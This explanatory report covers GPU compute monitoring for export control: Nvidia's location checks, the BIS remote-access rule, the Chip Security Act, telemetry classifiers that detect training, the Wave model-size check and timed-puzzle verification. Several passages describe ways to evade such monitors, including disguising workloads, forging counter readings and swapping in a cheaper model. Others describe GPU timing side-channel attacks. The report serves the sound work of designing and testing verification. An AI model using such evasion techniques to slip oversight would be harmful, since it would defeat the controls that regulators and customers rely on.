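Early users who chose the service liked it. In Nvidia's launch post, Chuan Li, chief scientific officer of the American cloud company Lambda, praised its alerts for catching failing parts. Companies that sell into Southeast Asia are more wary of the combined effect of the new rules. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) includes an interview with Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois supplier with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supports keeping chips from smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region", because customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. His company will still adopt Fleet Intelligence if that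 helps its customers get approval for GPUs. He complained about delay and paperwork, but tenants may care more than a supplier does about telemetry that describes their work.

Those tenants might also be able to refuse. The agent runs inside the server's operating system, which the tenant controls under a bare-metal rental. The provider would need the tenant's cooperation, perhaps as a condition of the lease.

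### Locating a chip by signal delay

Nvidia estimates a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report from December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool Nvidia requires combines this delay with telemetry from the server.

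The method works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose that a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip must be within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. More generally,

*d* ≤ 100 × *T*,

where *d* is the distance in kilometres and *T* is the round-trip time in milliseconds. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km from Singapore, so any reply that arrives within 19 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China. Bangkok is only about 800 km from the Chinese border, and a server there would need a reply within 8 milliseconds.

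Cables bend and routers delay messages, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within every circle. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond, so small network delays would spoil that accuracy.

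An operator can slow a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A poor connection also slows replies, so an honest operator might fail to prove that its data centre is in Malaysia, and someone would have to visit to check.

The reply also has to come from the right chip. If ordinary software could answer, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply on behalf of GPUs in China. To prevent this, the server can send a fresh random number that the GPU must sign with a key stored on the chip. Relaying the number to China and back would make the delay longer. Older chips are easier to impersonate because Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation on them.

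The system also contains a public internet address and a "compute zone", which are weaker evidence of location. An operator can disguise the address by routing traffic through another country. The compute zone, under which a server appears in the portal, is a label that the operator supplies when enrolling the server.

A delay check needs very little information about the workload. The random number and the signature are unrelated to the model, and the delay depends mainly on distance and network traffic. A busy chip might answer slightly later than an idle one, but the server could keep that difference out of its records by storing only whether the reply met the time limit. One such check a day would produce 365 bits a year, nearly all the same, whereas the minute-by-minute log produces almost 29 million numbers a year, many of which depend on what the customer is running.

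The chips' location may itself be confidential, for example if they belong to an army. For most cloud customers, revealing the location is a minor disclosure, since the provider already knows where its buildings are.

### The remote-access rule

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in China uses it over the internet. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions in this way, by renting computing power from data centres in third countries.

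The rule took effect on 19 November. An overseas data centre now needs a US licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. US export rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Martin adds that companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

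To work out whether it needs a licence, a data centre operator has to know where each customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it supplies to the Chinese ones. Chip telemetry can't show where a customer is headquartered, because a GPU runs the same kernels for a company from Shenzhen as for one from Singapore. The operator has to get that from contracts and ownership records. Billing records, which every provider already keeps, can largely show how much computing power it supplies to Chinese customers.

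The rule thus requires providers to find out who their customers are, but not what those customers compute, which is the information side channels could reveal. For a company that needs to hide the existence of a project, disclosing its identity may still be more damaging than disclosing what it computes.

Nvidia is asking for similar information itself. Faisal cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must now give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips to them. Nvidia declined to comment. These lists could make the telemetry much more sensitive. Nvidia might see from a cluster's log that somebody trained a large model in March, and if it can match the cluster to a customer on the list, it also learns which company did. Nvidia develops AI models too and sells chips to that company's competitors, so a customer has reason to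 ask whether the contract keeps the telemetry separate from the customer lists.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of chip tracking, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under its central provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The provision concerns where chips end up, and does not require data about workloads or a way to switch chips off.

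How much the law would expose depends on the mechanism the department chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists options including data centre inspections, written declarations by companies, and signals from the chip that reveal its location. An inspection shows the inspector the building and the number of chips, while a location signal reveals a transmission delay. If the department instead accepted Fleet Intelligence with its default settings, compliance would also send a year of workload telemetry to Nvidia.

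Supporters can point to a real smuggling problem. By December 2025, the US Justice Department had brought criminal cases over alleged attempts to smuggle Nvidia chips worth more than $160 million to China, according to the Reuters report. An automatic check can run every day at almost no cost, whereas a site visit shows only where a chip was on one day. If the government collects only a delay measurement, honest customers reveal very little.

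The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The objection is partly valid for older chips and for data centres deliberately kept off the internet, where outside signals can't reach the chips. Every exporter would also have to pay to comply, while a determined smuggler might find a way around the requirements.

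Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private, and that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, asked for confirmation. But Nvidia had by then released Fleet Intelligence, and two weeks later it presented the software as its tool against smuggling. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for Nvidia's newest chips, though the association's doubts may still hold for members that have built nothing comparable.

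Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, instead criticizes the bill as too weak. The bill describes inspections as "periodic", and an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by arriving at random times or with very little notice. Rehman also objects to the bill's long deadlines, which exceed those in the 2025 version.

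The bill gained support quickly in late 2026. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the committee on export controls the same day. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

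Negotiators included the Chip Security Act in the defence bill text they released on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The bill still needed final votes in both chambers the following day.

### The dispute over backdoors

American calls for location checks have caused Nvidia trouble in China. In 2025, the country's top cybersecurity regulator called the company in for questioning about whether its products contain backdoors, hidden ways for the US to get past a chip's security. Nvidia strongly denied it. "There is no kill switch," the company said that December, when it confirmed that it had location software. It added that its servers cannot write data back to a chip.

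A location check does not need a backdoor or a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a number and send it back, which gives the server no control over the chip. Software experts quoted in the Reuters report agreed that Nvidia could verify location without weakening its chips' security. Outside researchers can also read the agent's code to see whether it does more than Nvidia discloses.

Customers can't inspect the whole system by reading the published code, which covers the agent but not the firmware on the chip or the software on Nvidia's servers. The agent's commands also run with administrator rights, so customers have to trust or check each update as well as the version they first installed.

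China's more serious worry is probably that the US government could use American law to make Nvidia hand over data or change its software. A statement about how the software works today can't rule that out. Nvidia described the service as optional, for instance, but within a year that was no longer true for foreign neoclouds.

The lack of a kill switch does little to protect confidentiality. A read-only connection prevents Nvidia from interfering with a customer's training run, but lets it see when the run began and how many chips took part. Even without a kill switch, Nvidia can put pressure on customers who refuse to be monitored, by withholding partner status or declining to sell them the next generation of chips. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia's GPUs might fear that almost as much as a remote shutdown.

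## Telling training from inference with a GPU's own counters

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is doing. Two systems published in 2026 are meant to find that out from counters that software can read on an ordinary Nvidia GPU. Rahman and Tajdari (June 2026) take nine coarse readings once a second to decide whether the GPU is training a model. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed counts for each kernel to check whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as someone claims. Both teams call their method privacy-preserving, which fits the coarse readings fairly well, but the detailed counts reveal much of the model's architecture to anyone who sees them.

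### How training stands out

For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, because the backward pass takes twice as much as the forward pass. A developer can spread this extra work out over time, but can't change the weights without doing it.

Average readings are still unreliable, because a GPU that serves many users can be just as busy as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 difficult non-training cases on an H100, and about 35% had an arithmetic intensity (the number of operations per byte of data moved) within the range typical of training.

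Changes in the counters over time are more useful. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, and when several GPUs work together, they exchange results in each step. Power and traffic rise and fall with each step, while memory use climbs and then levels off. Activity on an inference server depends more on when requests arrive.

The monitoring software divides the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 features for each window. Most are simple statistics, such as the average, maximum and spread of each reading. Others compare power, memory use and processor use with their values a few seconds earlier to detect cycles. A few track how quickly memory fills after a job starts.

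A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount. The trees differ because each is built from a different random sample of the labelled recordings. Together they give a probability that the GPU is training, and the monitor raises a flag if that probability passes a chosen threshold.

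In the version meant for real use, one forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and memory and uses only patterns over time. Rahman and Tajdari designed it this way to keep the classifier from memorizing particular chips and models. This could also help privacy, because the absolute level of memory use reveals more about a model's size than any of the other eight readings.

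### Accuracy and false alarms

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, on models of up to 70 billion weights, and the researchers tried to disguise about half of these. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

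The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the windows from runs it had not seen. It caught 98.9% of the windows from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy. Accuracy falls when a developer disguises a workload in a way that is new to the classifier.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce many false alarms because a monitor classifies so many windows. A single GPU that served users all day would produce 2,880 windows, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them as training. If only one window in a hundred were training, then out of 10,000 windows the classifier would correctly flag 99 of the 100 training windows and wrongly flag 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

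A regulator looking for very large training runs could ignore most of these alarms, because such a run would set them off on thousands of GPUs for weeks. It could also raise the threshold, but it would then miss more training. Neither step would help much if a customer's ordinary work happens to resemble training, since the same workload may set off false alarms hour after hour. To clear itself, that customer would have to show the provider or the regulator more of what it was doing, which takes time and gives up some privacy.

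The error rate could be quite different in a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs at a time, all in one machine, and did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, which are a large part of commercial AI work.

Their classifier transferred well to new chips, with accuracy above 99% when they left one GPU model out of the training data and tested on it. The classifier had already seen many of the programs on other chips, so this is better evidence about new hardware than about new kinds of work. A classifier trained on only one GPU model did much worse, and its accuracy sometimes fell below 50% when it was moved from a gaming card to a data-centre chip. A monitor therefore needs labelled recordings from many kinds of hardware.

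### Estimating the size of a training run

A positive result from the classifier could come from a student adapting a small open model or a company training one of the largest models. Enforcing rules with compute thresholds therefore also requires estimating the number of operations.

Coarse power readings can provide one. The experiment in *flop around and find out llm training workload size* used two V100s, an older type of data-centre GPU, and read their power twice a second. The simplest version of the method estimates the number of operations *F* as

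*F* = (*E* − *P* × *t*) / *e*,

where *E* is the energy used above the idle level, *P* is a fixed overhead in power, *t* is the length of the run and *e* is the energy per operation. The experimenter found *P* and *e* by calibrating on known training runs, then tested the formula on others. There were 88 configurations in all, with different widths, depths and batch sizes.

The median error was 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the GPUs to the formula raised it to 15.1%, but a small neural network that used all three signals lowered it to 10.4%. The error rose to about 25% when a developer tried to hide operations. The test runs used small models training on random text, and the largest real runs use tens of thousands of GPUs, so the error at full scale is still unknown.

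The result for power alone is encouraging for privacy. A verifier might be able to check a threshold using only the type of chip and each run's total energy and length, without records of memory use or of how power changed from second to second.

### Protecting the readings from tampering

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. A cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the machine they run on, so the provider can take the readings itself. An operator hiding training from a regulator controls all the software, so it can forge the readings.

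For this second case, Rahman and Tajdari say that the hardware must provide three protections:

1. The monitor reads the counters by a path that the operator can't alter, for example through a protected area of the GPU's firmware.
2. A key built into the hardware signs the readings on their way to the verifier. The signature also covers a fresh random number, so that the operator can't replay old readings from a permitted job.
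3. The machine attests to the monitoring software, including the classifier, so that the operator can't substitute a version that labels everything as inference.

An outside power meter can partly check the first of these. The researchers compared NVML's power readings with those of a household smart plug across 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt reported by NVML corresponded to about 0.97 watts more at the wall.

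With these protections in place, the operator could run the attested classifier next to the GPU and send the verifier only the result, not the log. The customer would then only have to trust that the software discards the readings.

### How much nine readings can carry

Rahman and Tajdari base their privacy claim on the kinds of information the readings leave out. They don't calculate how much information the readings could still carry, so the estimates that follow are not theirs.

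Suppose that each reading carries about ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 values. Over a day, one GPU then produces

9 × 10 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 bits,

or just under one megabyte. At that rate, one GPU's log would need almost 400 years to carry the 140 gigabytes of a 16-bit model with 70 billion weights. The earlier estimate of 120 years was shorter because it allowed 32 bits per reading.

The small volume of data protects the weights less in a large cluster. Ten thousand GPUs would produce 9.7 gigabytes of readings a day and pass 140 gigabytes in about two weeks. Even then, no known method could recover the weights from the logs. GPUs in the same training run do nearly the same thing at the same time, so their logs mostly duplicate one another, and the value of any single weight has almost no effect on a chip's power draw over a whole second.

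A developer's smaller secrets fit easily into a megabyte. Memory use is the most obvious risk. A common way of training stores about 16 bytes per weight, because the optimizer keeps several extra numbers for each one. If eight GPUs each have 70 gigabytes in use, their combined 560 gigabytes could hold a model of about 35 billion weights. If each GPU keeps its own full copy, the limit is closer to 4 billion. The true figure is lower in both cases because training also needs memory for temporary results, and software that reserves memory in advance makes it harder to estimate. Still, a competitor would learn roughly what class of model the developer was building.

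The rhythm of the power readings can also show how long each training step takes. With one reading a second, an observer can directly measure any cycle longer than about two seconds. The classifier already uses this rhythm, because one of its features comes from a Fourier transform of the power signal, which finds repeating patterns.

Step time becomes more revealing in combination with other estimates. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The number of tokens in each step is therefore

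*B* = *C* × *t* / (6 × *N*),

where *C* is the cluster's speed in operations per second, *t* is the step time and *N* is the number of weights. Consider 1,000 H100s that together perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and take ten seconds per step. If memory use suggests a model with 70 billion weights, each step covers about 9.5 million tokens.

That number is the batch size, one of the training settings (also called hyperparameters) that developers choose with care. Someone who holds the log from Rahman and Tajdari's monitor may be able to estimate the batch size even though, as they say, the monitor never accesses hyperparameters. The estimate depends on several uncertain inputs and might be wrong by a factor of two. A monitor could prevent this by deleting each window's readings once the classifier has processed them.

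### Checking a model's size kernel by kernel

Wave's minimum-size check is designed for a different problem. A customer who pays to use a large model over the internet can't see which model produces the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that a provider can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and that customers find this difficult to detect from the answers alone. The same technique can check a maximum size, which might interest a regulator that had set a limit.

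The method relies on the fact that the size of a matrix determines how much arithmetic it takes to use it. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. In a square layer of width *d*, one token is a row of *d* numbers and the weights form a *d* × *d* matrix, so the layer takes 2*d*² operations. If a counter records 33,554,432 operations for that kernel, then

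*d*² = 33,554,432 / 2 = 16,777,216, and *d* = 4,096.

Anyone who can read the counter has found the width of the layer without seeing a single weight.

One counter is not always enough, because four tokens passing together through a layer of width 2,048 also take 33,554,432 operations. The number of bytes loaded from memory can distinguish the two cases. At 16 bits per weight, the wider layer has about 34 megabytes of weights and the narrower one about 8 megabytes. sept-usc's *Wave*, the collection of code and data that accompanies the paper, compares measured bytes with theoretical values for one group of layers.

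An observer who knows the width can also estimate the size of the whole model. A standard transformer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights in each block, and the observer can count the blocks because the same sequence of kernels repeats for each one. With a width of 4,096 and 32 blocks, the total is about 6.4 billion weights.

Wave does not need to settle on one exact size. It searches for a model that would break the claimed limit and still be consistent with the counters. If the search finds one, the claim fails. The researchers tested this with limits set at 0.75 and 1.25 times the model's true size:

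| Check | Claimed limit | Is the claim true? | Correct result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 0.75 × true size | Yes | No smaller model fits |
| Minimum size | 1.25 × true size | No | A smaller model fits |
| Maximum size | 0.75 × true size | No | A larger model fits |
| Maximum size | 1.25 × true size | Yes | No larger model fits |

The minimum-size tests used versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on two gaming GPUs and an H100. The maximum-size tests used only 14 variants of a single small design, most of which broke up its layers to make the model look smaller.

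A margin of 25% seems adequate for catching a dishonest provider, because substituting a slightly smaller model saves little money. Replacing a model of 70 billion weights with one of 8 billion would cut the size by almost 90%. A regulator with a strict limit might want a more precise test. The check doesn't measure quality, so a provider could pass it with a large but badly trained model, though that would save nothing on computing.

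### The cost of detailed counters

Wave collects its counts with Nsight Compute, a tool Nvidia makes to help programmers speed up their kernels. A GPU can record only a few types of event at once, so the tool often runs the same kernel several times to collect them all. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this causes a slowdown of 1,200 to 5,300%, so an answer that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds.

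Profiling is too slow to run on every request, but a provider could profile a small sample. Profiling one request in 10,000 would add about half a percent to the total computing time, even at the slowest rate. Wave's minimum-size tests needed only two generated tokens per measurement, which would reduce the added time further.

Profiling only a sample of requests makes the result harder to trust, because the provider operates the machine and knows when the profiler is running. It could use the promised model for the profiled requests and a cheaper one for the rest. To prevent this, someone other than the provider would have to choose the requests, and the hardware would have to prove that the counter readings came from those requests.

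A chip designed for monitoring could avoid both the delay and the sampling. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes adding small monitoring units to the GPU's processors and a validator that compares each kernel's counts with stored reference values. The comparison happens alongside the computation, so it slows the GPU very little. Such a chip could keep the counts private and report only whether they matched. However, it would need reference values for every permitted program, which suits a known and approved model better than a secret one. Chip makers would also have to build these parts into new GPUs, whereas Wave runs on existing ones.

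### What Wave keeps private

Wave never reads the weights, the user's text or the program's code. *Verifiable AI*, Li's page about the research of one of Wave's co-authors, describes the wider aim as giving users evidence about which model ran without revealing sensitive data.

But the architecture is sensitive too. Monfared and colleagues list it first among the things that monitoring must not leak. Rahman and Tajdari's monitor reveals clues to a model's size as a by-product, but Wave is designed to measure size by calculating limits on the architecture.

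The final answer can still be quite private, since "at least 70 billion weights" gives a customer only one fact, which the provider may already have advertised. But whoever performs the calculation sees far more, because the published code saves the full Nsight reports and extracts the counts for each kernel before it runs the size check. Someone with those files could work out the number of layers and the width of each, and would have little reason to settle for a lower limit on the model's size.

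A customer who receives the raw counts can check the result, but also learns the design of the provider's model. If the provider keeps the counts private, the customer has to accept the provider's result without checking it, unless both sides trust an independent auditor or protected hardware to do the calculation.

Raw counts may also reveal more than the architecture. Ding and colleagues' attack on medical prompts also relied on separate readings for each kernel, although it works only on mixture-of-experts models. *TranScope* (2026) found that counters on ordinary processors differ depending on whether a model's input resembles its training data. The number of clock cycles and certain memory operations differed even though the inputs were all the same length and should have required equal work. The GPU counters in Wave might not behave the same way, but the finding suggests that a provider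 shouldn't assume a file of event counts contains nothing about its training data. Adding noise to the counters could hide small differences like these, but enough noise to hide the width of a layer would also defeat the size check.

### Publishing telemetry as a shared baseline

Research on all of these methods lacks realistic recordings. Large AI companies run jobs on thousands of GPUs but are unlikely to publish labelled measurements of them. Independent researchers can't afford jobs that large, so they can only label small ones. One proposal is for publicly funded computing centres to publish telemetry from real workloads, with each job labelled. Researchers in any country could then train classifiers on the same data and look for ways to defeat them. The centres might later add network traffic and physical measurements of power and radio emissions.

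Switzerland is the suggested place to start. Its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and was used to train Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public. Nine readings a second from each GPU would take up about one megabyte a day, or about ten gigabytes a day for the whole machine, which is small enough to store and share easily.

Publishing the log would expose very little about Apertus itself, because the model's architecture is already public. It would also show when each run started, how often it crashed, how efficiently the team used its chips, and perhaps which experiments the team abandoned. Many public projects could accept that, but other users of the same machine might not, particularly if they work with companies or on unpublished research. The centre would need to leave out their jobs or ask for their consent.

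The greater risk falls on developers who never take part. A large public library of labelled recordings would help a rival or thief interpret a private log they had obtained. Without the library, mainly chip makers and large cloud companies would have that advantage. Evaders could also use it to practise disguising their workloads.

A good argument for publishing anyway is that customers without such a library can't judge what they are giving away. With public recordings, a developer could test how much nine readings a second reveal about a known model before agreeing to have its own chips monitored. The centres could also begin with slow, coarse readings and hold back the per-kernel counts, which expose far more and aren't needed to detect training.

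A voluntary scheme would mostly cover organizations that nobody suspects of hiding anything. It would help researchers develop monitoring methods, but for that reason it could not show that a country or company was keeping to an agreement. It would also leave the problem of forged readings unsolved, since the published data would come from operators with no reason to cheat.

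## Testing how busy a GPU is with timed puzzles

An operator that controls its own machines can forge any reading they report. Monfared and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell how busy a GPU is without trusting its counters, its drivers or its host computer. In their scheme, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is running something else, its answer arrives late, and the operator can't hide the delay by editing a log.

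Testing a GPU with timed puzzles also helps protect the customer's secrets, because the verifier receives only the answers to its puzzles and the time each one took. But those times depend on what else the chip is doing, so they reveal some information about the customer's workload.

The scheme could be used with four levels of trust in the machine:

1. **Neither the host nor the GPU is trusted.** Both may run modified software designed to deceive the verifier.
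2. **The host has a trusted execution environment.** It can reliably generate the puzzles and record the answers, but the GPU might still misbehave.
3. **Both run in the chip maker's confidential computing mode.** This protects the customer's data but doesn't guarantee an honest account of how much computing the GPU does.
4. **The host is trusted and the GPU is not.** An example is a tamper-resistant computer with an ordinary graphics card.

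The researchers focus on the case with no trust at all, partly because attackers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. They describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of GPU use, not proof of it.

### The time limit

In each round, the verifier generates a random number, builds a batch of puzzles from it, starts a clock and sends the batch. The random number prevents the operator from preparing answers in advance. The GPU solves the puzzles and returns a single hash of all the solutions. The verifier checks the hash and subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from the time taken.

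After several rounds, the verifier calculates the average time *T* and accepts that the GPU is working at the required rate if

*T* ≤ 1/λ_min,

where λ_min is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. If λ_min is 0.05, for instance, the limit is 20 seconds. In the experiments, a T4, a small data-centre GPU, took 19.0 seconds on average to solve one type of puzzle when it had nothing else to do, so it would pass. When it was also running Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, it took 51.6 seconds and would fail.

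This simple rule would often accuse honest operators, because some puzzles depend on luck. If solving times follow the exponential distribution that the researchers observed, an idle T4 would exceed the 20-second limit in more than a third of tests that average 20 rounds. The paper's appendix gives a more careful rule, which accepts the GPU if the total time for *n* rounds is at most

χ² / (2λ_min) + *n* × *t*₀,

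where *t*₀ is the network allowance and χ² comes from a standard statistical table. For 20 rounds and a 5% risk of rejecting a chip that works at exactly the required rate, χ² is 55.8. The limit is then 558 seconds plus the network allowance, or about 28 seconds per round.

The paper doesn't report error rates, but its average times allow a rough estimate. Under the more careful rule, an idle T4 would fail about 3% of the time. A T4 running Qwen2.5-7B would pass less than 1% of the time, but one running TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, would pass about a quarter of the time. A test with more rounds would detect TinyLlama more reliably, but 20 rounds already take more than six minutes.

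### Four kinds of puzzle

Each puzzle tests a different part of the GPU.

**Hash puzzles** measure how much parallel computation a GPU does. The GPU must find an input whose hash falls below a target value, and the only known method is to try many inputs. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* tries on average. The verifier can check the answer with one calculation. Cryptocurrency miners solve similar puzzles, known as proof of work. The researchers use Argon2, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory, so that other kinds of chip have less of an advantage.

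**Verifiable delay functions** measure sequential speed. The GPU starts with a number, squares it, divides by a fixed number *N*, keeps the remainder and repeats. With *N* = 77 and a starting value of 2, the sequence is 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a chain, although a GPU can run hundreds of separate chains at once. In practice *N* is the product of two huge primes, which are kept secret because anyone who knew them could take a shortcut. The GPU also returns a short proof that lets the verifier check the result without repeating the work. The time taken hardly depends on luck. A T4 took 5.216 seconds for about a million steps, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds.

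**Matrix puzzles** measure the speed of the GPU's tensor cores. The GPU keeps multiplying pairs of large random matrices, *A* and *B*, until a hash of their product *C* meets a target. The verifier checks the product by picking a random list of numbers *r* and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so it passes five checks at most one time in 32. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. But the answer includes *C*, which at 32 bits per number fills 4.3 gigabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit connection would take longer than an idle H100 needs to solve the puzzle.

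**The memory-residency test** checks whether data is still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier fills a large part of that memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At unpredictable moments, about once a minute on average, it sends a new random number, which the GPU must hash together with the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In tests with a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which was easy to detect even over a network.

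### Delays and costs

The researchers ran language models and the puzzles on the same GPU to see how other work affects solving times. The table gives the averages in seconds.

| Puzzle | GPU | No other work | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5-7B | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | T4 | 19.0 | 33.3 | 51.6 | Not tested |
| Delay function | T4 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 (Llama 2) |
| Matrix | H100 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 (Qwen2.5-72B) |

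Every model caused a clear delay, but the models were only answering prompts, and each test used a single GPU. The tests did not cover training, which is a significant gap because covert training is one of the paper's main concerns.

The puzzles also slow down legitimate work. In ten-minute runs with five language models, the hash, delay-function and matrix puzzles all used extra power and took up memory, and the models generated text noticeably more slowly. A large cluster would have this overhead on every chip for as long as the monitoring lasted.

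A puzzle based on useful work might avoid much of the waste. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) develops a way for a computer to prove it has done work by performing matrix multiplications that someone needs. Monfared and colleagues chose random matrices because they are simpler. Random matrices also help privacy because they contain nothing about the customer. A proof built from a model's own multiplications would need extra protection to keep the weights and data secret.

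The memory test barely affects power or speed, because the GPU does nothing for it between challenges, but it occupies a lot of memory. In the experiment, a 60-gigabyte block left the customer 36 of the H100's 96 gigabytes. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-7B fitted into the remaining space, but the compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B, at 48 gigabytes, did not. With that model, part of the block spilled into the host's memory and the answers came late.

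### What the delays reveal

The correct answer to a delay-function puzzle is the same whatever else the chip is running, so only the timing can reveal anything about the customer's work. Suppose an answer takes between 5 and 10 seconds, depending on that work, and the verifier can distinguish delays 0.02 seconds apart. Each answer then reveals at most about 8 bits. A GPU that solved puzzles all day would give about 12,000 answers, or roughly 12 kilobytes. That is about 1% of the size of the daily log from the nine NVML readings, but if the delays depend on the model's architecture, it is still enough to describe it.

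Monfared and colleagues did not measure this leakage, but they acknowledge in an appendix that delays may correlate with other work on the chip and could expose coarse patterns of behaviour. Their results support this concern, since each model they tested produced a different average delay. Llama 2 used six times as much memory as TinyLlama but slowed the delay-function puzzle less. They explain that some models rely mainly on tensor cores and others on the GPU's general-purpose cores. A verifier that sent several kinds of puzzle could therefore learn which parts of the chip a workload uses most, and compare that profile with those of known models.

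Attackers have identified workloads by timing their own small tasks on a shared GPU. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) repeatedly timed an empty loop while another program trained one of 20 image models. The GPU switches between programs, so the loop's timing showed how long the other program ran at each turn. The attack identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.4% across three generations of GPU (100% would mean no missed or false identifications). When the number of other programs varied widely, the score fell to about 50% in the worst case.

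*TEXAS* (Motta, 2026), a master's thesis, used two timed tasks to sort 30 workloads into five categories, including language models and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier's F1 score was above 0.90 for identifying the category and between 0.63 and 0.96 for the exact model. Models with similar designs were the hardest to tell apart. The classifier had to be retrained for each type of GPU.

Timing can expose how a customer has configured an application. *PolicySniff* determined whether an AI agent had instructions to ask for approval before taking important actions. The attacker timed its own tasks while the agent ran on the same A100 GPU, and identified the setting with 94% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each setting). The attacker had to know the exact task and practise on both settings first. The attack was easy to notice because it roughly tripled the agent's response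 time.

A verifier using the puzzles would get much less detail than Kim and colleagues did. They used loops lasting milliseconds and a timer with a resolution of half a microsecond. The puzzles take seconds, so each delay combines thousands of intervals that Kim and colleagues could measure separately, and variations in network delay add further noise. This protection depends on keeping the puzzles long. A verifier allowed to run any code could run Kim and colleagues' attack, so the two sides should agree on the puzzle program in advance.

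Some timing signals also cross from one GPU to another. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed one GPU's reads from the host's memory to estimate the length of a language model's answers on another GPU in the same server. Their estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly. The signal appeared only when the model sent a steady stream of data to the host's memory, and it was too weak to use in a test with realistic commercial serving software. Still, a verifier with permission to time one customer's GPU might also detect activity on the GPU of another customer who never agreed to monitoring.

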